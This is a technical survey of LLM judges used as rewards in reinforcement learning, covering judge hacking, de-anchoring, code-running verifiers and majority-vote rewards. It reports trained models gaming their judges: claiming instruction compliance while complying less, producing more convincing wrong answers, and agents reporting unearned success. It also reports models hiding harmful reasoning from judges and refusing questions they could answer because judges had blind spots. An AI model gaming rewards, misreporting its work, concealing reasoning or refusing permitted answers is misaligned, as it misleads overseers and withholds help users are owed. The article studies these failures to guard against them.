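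In its 2025 report on Kimi K2, Moonshot AI describes a model that uses rubrics to compare its own responses to open-ended prompts in pairs. The rubrics cover general qualities such as clarity, and include rules against known tricks, such as opening with praise for the user or explaining why the response is good. Moonshot also keeps training the judge on problems with checkable answers, to give its judgement an objective basis. Moonshot warns that the rules may favour confident answers where doubt would be more appropriate.

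This design assumes that a model that practices grading mathematics also gets better at grading essays. Kimi K2's benchmark results are for the finished model, so we can't tell from them whether this happened or how much self-grading contributed.

For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek dropped separate reward models that output a score. The network that writes the responses also grades them against rubrics, and RL trains it to do both. DeepSeek argues that the model can then use its full reasoning ability when it grades, and that a small, varied set of human annotations is enough. DeepSeek calls the scoring highly robust, but its description of the method doesn't include the judge's rate of agreement with people, the number of annotations or a comparison with a separate judge. Distillation could carry any flaws in the grading into the final model.

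A model that grades its own answers may not catch its own factual errors. If it has wrongly learned that a drug is safe during pregnancy, it may recommend the drug and then mark the advice as correct. A judge from another developer might not have learned the same error. Training the model to grade would help only if the human annotations covered that drug or something similar.

### What the judge is allowed to see

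A developer can hide a model's reasoning from the judge that scores its response. DeepSeek's helpfulness model scored only R1's final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to judge how useful the response was to the user while interfering as little as possible with the reasoning. Its safety model scored the whole response, since harmful content can also appear in the reasoning. Checking the reasoning for harm makes sense for R1, whose users can read it.

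GRPO still trains reasoning that is hidden from the judge. A high-scoring summary reinforces the reasoning that came before it, whatever that reasoning contains, but the judge can't reward the reasoning for how it looks.

In 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall a written safety policy without having it in the prompt. OpenAI first sampled responses from a model that did have the policy in its prompt. A judge model with the same policy scored the reasoning and the answer together, and OpenAI kept the responses that scored well. It then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining data. In the RL stage that followed, OpenAI hid the reasoning from the judge to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning.

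Reading the reasoning helps a judge remove bad examples from a fixed batch. But during RL, a judge that penalizes harmful thoughts could teach the model to leave them out of its written reasoning while still acting on them. R1's safety model read the reasoning during RL, so it carried this risk.

Other information can also mislead a judge. Yu and colleagues at Huawei hide the image when their judge grades answers to questions about it, because the judge might otherwise work out the answer from the image and credit a response that never states it. Zhao and colleagues give a similar explanation for why large judges accept empty responses. When a program can check a criterion, the Huawei team uses the language model only to extract a value from the response. The team hides the target value during extraction so that the model can't copy it, then compares the two values in code.

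The Huawei team trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three collections of image questions. The full method raised the average score over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewarding only the final answer. The method also adds rubrics and a new scoring formula, so these gains can't be credited to hiding information. However, the team reports that hiding information reduced false positives in separate audits.

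### Judges that run code and look for evidence

Some criteria are hard to check just by reading. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) compared two judges on a prompt asking for a college recommendation in which the letter "p" appears at least 15 times. One response had 16 p's and the other had 13. Both judges had a rubric that included the 15-letter minimum. Liu and Wang's judge, which can run Python, counted the letters and chose correctly in all six attempts. The other judge, which could only read, chose the wrong response all six times.

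Liu and Wang used rejection sampling to train this judge. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a rubric from the prompt alone, then graded two responses separately without knowing which one was labeled as preferred in an existing dataset. They kept the result if the preferred response scored higher, which happened for 73% of 41,388 pairs. As with STaR's multiple-choice questions, guesses can pass this filter, because a judge that picked at random would match the dataset's label about half the time.

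They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO against different judges. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as word limits. The last column counts the responses in which the model explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions.

| Judge used in training | Strict IFEval score | Responses claiming compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.1% | 1 |
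| Rubric-ARM-8B, reads only | 63.4% | 56 |
| Rubric-RM-8B, reads only | 75.0% | 1 |
| Liu and Wang's judge, runs code | 76.0% | At most 2 |

With Rubric-ARM as the judge, the model learned to claim that it had followed the instructions while following them less often. It still gained 9 points on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, but only 2.5 points after an adjustment for style. Code that counts letters gives the same result whatever the response claims, so a judge that runs code would prevent this kind of hacking. Neither Rubric-ARM nor Rubric-RM can run code, yet the model trained with Rubric-RM behaved well. A judge that only reads responses therefore makes this hacking possible but doesn't necessarily cause it.

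Liu and Wang's judge still grades qualities such as how vivid a story is by reading, because code can't measure them. The reward ranks responses first by how many firm requirements they meet and uses the quality grades only to break ties, so good writing can't make up for a missed word limit.

Judges of agents need to gather more evidence, because an agent may report success without having done the work. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) introduces SAURON, a judge that examines the record of the agent's actions and the final state of the computer. It accepts a claim only after checking it against the source. SAURON caught 97% of planted failures, some of which imitated reward hacking, and wrongly flagged 2% of clean runs.

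Even with this accuracy, many of the runs accepted on hard tasks could be failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts and SAURON does as well on real failures as on planted ones. It would accept 98 of the successes and 27 of the 900 failures, so 22% of the accepted runs would be failures. RL could raise that share if the agent learned to leave evidence that misleads the judge.

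## What a model learns from a judge that lacks the answer

Nobody can say exactly how often a judge is wrong when it grades essays. Several experiments in 2026 therefore used questions with known answers but hid them from the judge. The model trains much as it would on a non-verifiable task, but the researchers can count the judge's mistakes.

### More convincing wrong answers

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K's grade-school math problems, using the model as its own judge. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and graded them without a reference answer. Zhou then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make accepted answers more likely than rejected ones. Zhou switched off the model's longer reasoning mode, so it wrote only short traces. This kept its accuracy low and gave the judge many wrong answers to grade.

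After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers to new problems, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and changed nothing else, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy stayed flat, so training on the judge's verdicts had caused the gap to widen.

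Even before training, this judge would have been a poor filter for collecting reasoning data. It accepted 96% of correct answers, but correct answers were so rare that 72% of the answers it accepted were wrong. After training, at least 78% of accepted answers were wrong.

A judge without a reference answer can check a solution by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, or by reading the solution and judging whether each step looks right. Reading takes less work, but most wrong solutions look right at nearly every step. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from a similar experiment. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The response correctly found that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted it with a score of 0.82 out of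 1.

Zhou describes such a judge as measuring plausibility instead of correctness. The two usually coincide, but training against the judge favours the wrong answers that look most plausible. In this experiment, the wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were well formed, unlike crude exploits such as the nonsense strings that some reference-based judges accept. They were also shorter on average than the wrong answers it had accepted before.

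### Where the gap can grow

Write $a$ for accuracy, $p$ for the judge's pass rate, and $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ for its false-positive and false-negative rates. The judge accepts a share $1-\rho^-$ of the correct answers and $\rho^+$ of the wrong ones, so

$$p-a = (1-a)\rho^+ - a\rho^- \;\le\; 1-a.$$

The bound on the right is little more than the fact that a pass rate can't exceed 100%, but it shows where a judge can do the most damage, as in these results for Qwen3-4B.

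| Task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, short traces | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| GSM-Plus (a variant of GSM8K), full reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

On GSM-Plus, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but there were few wrong answers. This leniency is most dangerous on problems the model usually gets wrong.

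Training doesn't always produce the gap. In a repeat with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

### Why a panel of judges accepts the same errors

An obvious remedy is to use several judges from different developers. Zhou tested the Qwen model's wrong answers on other judges that had not been used in the training.

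| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

The 55% is the lowest result from three runs, which averaged 65%. If the three judges' errors had been independent, all three would have accepted only 47% of the wrong answers in the 55% run. The panel did barely better than Llama alone.

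A simple model shows why. Suppose half of all wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 80% of the convincing ones and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 45% of wrong answers. If the judges' errors were independent, only 9% of wrong answers would pass all three. Instead, 26% pass, because the judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. If training makes all the wrong answers convincing, the share that passes rises to 51%. Zhou proves that the problem extends to any voting rule in which an extra vote to accept can never cause a rejection, as long as every judge responds to the same kind of plausibility.

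Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not part of this reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy, which the paper calls "de-anchoring", is to stop the judge from relying on the answer it is grading. The judge first solves the problem and commits to its own answer, then accepts the model's answer only if the two match.

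The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two. When Zhou showed it a solution and told it to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Requiring it to write its own answer first, with the solution still in view, reduced that to 1.2%.

A wrong answer passes this check only if it matches a wrong answer from the judge. So if the judge works independently, its false-positive rate can't exceed the share of problems it gets wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it could work through them, which gives a ceiling of 7%. The observed rate is lower because two wrong answers rarely match.

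When used as a training reward, the method accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the method prevented the inflation without teaching the model to solve more problems. Part of its advantage may come from extra computation. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that solved the problem could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write only 256.

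A de-anchored judge works like a reference-based judge that writes its own reference answer, so a wrong reference misleads it. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested this on code. A search program repeatedly generated solutions and kept those with the best combined score from visible tests and a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Each task had two runs of 96 programs, and hidden tests showed which solutions were correct. The table counts an evaluation as fooled if it gave a high score to a program that failed the hidden tests.

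| Task | Fooled, ordinary judge | Fooled, judge solves first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

The judge's program was correct for the intervals but failed some of the hidden tests for the durations. In one run on durations, the search settled on programs with exactly the same hidden-test score as the judge's own. Gozel also checked the default judge settings in nine popular evaluation packages from eight vendors. None of the 24 relevant settings made the judge commit to an answer first, and nine used the kind of recompute instruction that had failed for Zhou.

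### Wrong answers that stay local

A judge's mistakes don't always spread to new questions. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) ran 814 RL experiments in which a model either answers a factual question in a few words or replies "I don't know". The reward is 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore has the higher expected reward only if the grader accepts the answer more than half the time.

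The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 750 questions at a time and tested them on about 750 others. A fairly strong KL penalty kept the models close to their original behavior. The graders included the answer key, five judge models of 8 to 13 billion parameters that did not see the reference answers, and rules the researchers wrote to place errors where they wanted them.

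The models learned the wrong answers that their judges rewarded, but this was mostly limited to the questions used in training. On those questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained with it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. A grader that rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers gave a similar result. After training, it accepted about 84% of the model's wrong answers to training questions and 35% to 36% of those to new ones, as expected by chance.

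Correct verdicts added little to the models' knowledge either. Yue and Vance compared the trained models with untrained ones that sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained where the samples agreed least. When both abstained equally often, the models trained with the answer key scored slightly lower. By comparing individual answers before and after training, Yue and Vance estimate that a grader's knowledge corrected only about one more answer in a hundred. RL mainly taught the models to recognize their own uncertainty without drawing 32 samples.

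The models did learn the form of answer that a grader rewarded. When a grader rewarded long answers, the models wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

### Eleven rejected capitals

At their ordinary threshold, the judges accepted so many wrong answers that the models rarely learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until each judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained model's answers. On PopQA, one of the three question sets, 83% of Llama's answers were right, but the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted only 37% of all Llama's answers. It must therefore have rejected at least $1-0.37/0.83 \approx 55\%$ of the right ones, and which ones it rejected depended on its weaknesses as a judge.

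One such weakness was the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama correctly answered 12 of the 17 training questions of this kind, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, below the 98% threshold.

After training with the judge, Llama refused to answer 98% of new questions about former-state capitals and 1% of those about present-day capitals, counting only questions it had answered correctly before training. The judge's strictness explains part of this refusal. When Llama was trained instead with an answer key that also rejected correct answers at random, it abstained as often overall but refused about half of the former-state questions. Strictness explains much less for Qwen, which refused 82% of these questions after training with the judge and about 19% after training with random rejection.

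To test whether the 12 training answers were responsible, Yue and Vance removed the judge from training. They copied another judge's rejections into a fixed list, then changed only the verdicts on the 12 capitals by hand.

| Capitals rejected, out of 12 | New former-state capitals refused by Llama | By Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is the average of two runs. With a more lenient list, which accepted as many answers as the answer key, the same edit raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%. Its overall abstention rate was 8% or less in both cases.

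The reward may explain why a few rejections had such a large effect. Suppose the model can recognize a question about a former state but can't predict the verdict on a particular answer. With the strict list, wrong answers almost never earn a reward, so answering all 17 questions earns one at most 12 times, or 71%. After four more rejections, it earns one 8 times, or 47%, which is less than the reward of 0.5 for "I don't know". The best policy then changes from always answering to always refusing. This fits Llama's jump between the first two rows, but Qwen's refusals rose more gradually. Yue and Vance also found that a rule based only on expected rewards did not explain the differences between judges.

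The effect extended beyond former states. When asked new questions about which country a place is in, models trained with strict judges refused 83% of those that Llama had consistently answered correctly before training. Models trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and models trained with the answer key refused 3%.

### A jury of five and a blocked refusal

Yue and Vance then replaced the single judge with a majority vote of five judges. The jury separated right from wrong answers better than its individual members did, but at the same strictness it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 capitals. The resulting models refused 95% of the new questions about former-state capitals with Llama and 85% with Qwen.

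The judges gave low scores to the same answers. On PopQA, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A looser jury would have rejected only two to four of the 12 capitals, but the researchers did not train a model with one.

The models could still produce correct answers to most of the questions they refused. When Yue and Vance blocked "I don't know" and similar phrases, Llama gave the right capital for 95% of the former states it had refused to answer about, and Qwen for 90%. Most of these answers were the same as before training.

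Strict judges changed which answers the models withheld but had almost no effect on how many, so the usual totals don't reveal the problem. With strict judges, the models withheld 25.5 correct answers they could have given per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 with equally strict random rejection.

An answer key can also cause refusals. On NQ-open, another of the question sets, string matching against short references rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers. These errors were spread over all kinds of question, so the models learned to refuse questions of all kinds. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs ended up answering "I don't know" to everything. Unlike the models that withheld capitals, those four had also lost knowledge. When forced to answer, they were right only 4% of the time, compared with 26% before training.

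### Rewarding the model's own majority answer

Since a grader's knowledge hardly carried over, Yue and Vance tried a grader with no knowledge of its own. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the model. If at least 20 of them matched, the shared answer became the answer key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

Across six combinations of model and question set, training with this reward scored within 0.2 points of training with the real answer key on a 100-point scale. The models refused only 9% to 11% of the questions about capitals of former states. If a model answers "Rome" every time, this reward does not push it toward another answer, even if a judge would give "Rome" a low score.

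The exception was Qwen on TriviaQA, which scored 3.4 points lower than with the answer key. Qwen was overconfident on this dataset. When 20 to 25 samples agreed, the answer was right only 47% of the time. Requiring 27 matching samples solved the problem. A developer therefore needs some labelled questions to set the threshold, but not to train the model.

Majority votes have produced worse results when the developer keeps recomputing them during training. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* proves that rewarding agreement with the majority drives a model towards its most frequent answer, whether or not it is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong majorities are much more common on hard problems, and describes how each update makes the model more confident in those wrong answers. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026),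 all but one of the tested models developed problems during prolonged training on rewards from majority votes or their own confidence.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* why such training can work at first. Each update sums gradients from many prompts. If the batch grows from 64 prompts to 256, any part of the gradient that the prompts share quadruples, while unrelated errors only double. Errors that follow a common rule also quadruple, so a bigger batch doesn't help with them.

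An experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base reversed the rewards for 20% of responses and compared the resulting update with the one from the answer key. Reversing the rewards of randomly chosen responses barely changed the update's direction (estimated cosine of about 1). Reversing the rewards of the longest correct and shortest wrong responses instead lowered the cosine to 0.29. Errors in majority votes behaved like the random ones. A judge that repeatedly rejects one category is closer to the length-based case, where the errors follow a common rule.

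Even so, the runs' accuracy diverged. After 20 steps with the answer key, the majority answer from Qwen3-4B-Base was right on 84.5% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 77.2% after training on votes and 74.7% before training. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model gave a much weaker signal than fresh ones. A fixed vote may therefore be better for teaching a model when to abstain than for teaching it to solve harder problems.

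### Why errors spread in one study and stay local in another

Zhou found that training made wrong answers to new problems more convincing, while Yue and Vance found that rewarding a wrong answer mostly affected answers to the same question, though the experiments differ in several ways.

| | Zhou | Yue and Vance | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Short solution to a math problem | A few words | Full solution to a math problem |
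| Training | DPO | GRPO | GRPO |
| Pull towards the original model | Built into DPO | Explicit KL penalty | None |
| "I don't know" | No reward | Earns 0.5 | No reward |

The task is probably the most important difference. A model can learn to write persuasive solutions and use the same style on every new problem. A wrong capital has no working to make it persuasive, and learning to give it for one country doesn't carry over to the next. What spread in Zhou's experiment may therefore be closer to the form of an answer, which also spread in Yue's and Vance's. Zhou's short traces allowed this but kept accuracy low. With full reasoning, the gap was much smaller because there were fewer wrong answers.

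The two studies also measured different things. Yue and Vance compared each judge with other judges, which subtracts any error they all share, the kind that fooled Zhou's panel. By that measure, 9% of the effect on training questions carried over to new questions. When they compared the judges with graders that made random errors, 26% carried over.

The KL penalty explains some of the rest. Without it, 22% to 94% of the answers to new questions changed, compared with 8% to 17% with it. In two Llama runs with a lenient judge and no penalty, accuracy on new questions fell from 75% to 39%. The penalty can't be the only cause, since DPO also limits drift from the original model.

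The option to abstain changes what a model learns from a false rejection. In Zhou's experiment, rejecting an answer makes other answers to that problem more likely. If training rewards "I don't know", the model can safely give that reply to every question in a category. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Yue and Vance looked for category blind spots in open-ended requests but found that the judges' rejections were not concentrated in particular categories, so they did not train a model on that task.

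### A better judge or a bigger lead

A judge may be easier to exploit because it is poor at telling right answers from wrong, or because it is too weak compared with the model it grades. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, emphasize the second explanation. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. Accuracy on new problems rose to 72.6%, above the judge's own 66.7%, then fell as the model learned to exploit the judge. A model trained with an even weaker judge learned to exploit it faster.

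Wang tried to separate the two explanations with 12 pairings of model and judge. The models were Qwen2.5 with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and all but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they graded. Wang measured a judge's quality by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The judge's lead is the log-odds of its AUC minus the log-odds of the model's accuracy.

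If the size of a judge's lead determines how quickly the model learns to fool it, a judge with a bigger lead should take at least as long to fool. Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test this. The last column shows how much of the gap between the judge's starting false-positive rate and 100% the model eventually closed.

| Comparison | Model | Judge | Judge AUC | Lead | Half-fooled at step | Final level |
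|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 2.40 | 26 | 82% |
| 1 | 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 1.49 | 90 | 41% |
| 2 | 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 1.76 | 19 | 98% |
| 2 | 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.81 | 0.99 | 37 | 65% |

In both comparisons, the judge with the bigger lead failed sooner and more completely than the judge with the higher AUC. Over all 12 pairings, the final level correlated with AUC at −0.69 and with the lead at −0.30.

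This supports choosing a judge for its accuracy on the model's own samples, at least to limit how far exploitation goes. The evidence on speed is less clear, and Wang could not formally separate the two explanations with 12 pairings. The experiment also provides little evidence about the situation Kenton and colleagues studied, because Wang's only judge smaller than the model solved problems about as well as the model did.

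A judge's size is a poor substitute for measuring its AUC. The 0.5-billion-parameter model reached a final level of 37% against the Qwen judge, 67% against Llama and 85% against OLMo, although all three judges have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

No pairing raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points. When the reward came from the answer key, the larger model gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain. The flat accuracy can therefore be attributed to the judges only for the larger model.

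To help their judge, Kenton and colleagues trained the model to criticize its own solutions as well as write them, and the judge read both. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held up for much longer. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%. They limited criticisms to 150 words because, in early tests without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length.

### Checks before and after training

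The simplest check is to withhold the known answers to some questions from the judge and compare the share of responses it passes with the model's real accuracy throughout training. With 200 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 20% is about 3 points, so even a small set would reveal a gap like Zhou's. Asking another judge is a weaker check because judges make so many of the same errors.

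Before using a judge that answers first, a developer can have it try a sample of the tasks. Gozel did this with 12 calls per judge. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in one of three attempts, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time. As an ordinary judge on that task, Haiku was fooled by only 4 of 96 programs.

Yue and Vance recommend looking for blind spots by collecting the answers that the untrained model gives consistently and counting the judge's rejections by category. This needs no labels, since about 90% of such answers were right in their tests. But the categories must be narrow enough. Capitals as a whole had the lowest rejection rate of ten categories for Llama, because questions about familiar countries hid the blind spot on former states.

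After training, the developer can count refusals in the same categories, using questions that the original model answered correctly. Blocking "I don't know" as a response then shows whether the model can still produce the answers. When harvesting traces, the developer has to count the judge's rejections before fine-tuning. If the judge rejects nearly every trace in a category, the next model will get almost no examples of it, even if the checkpoint produced many correct ones.
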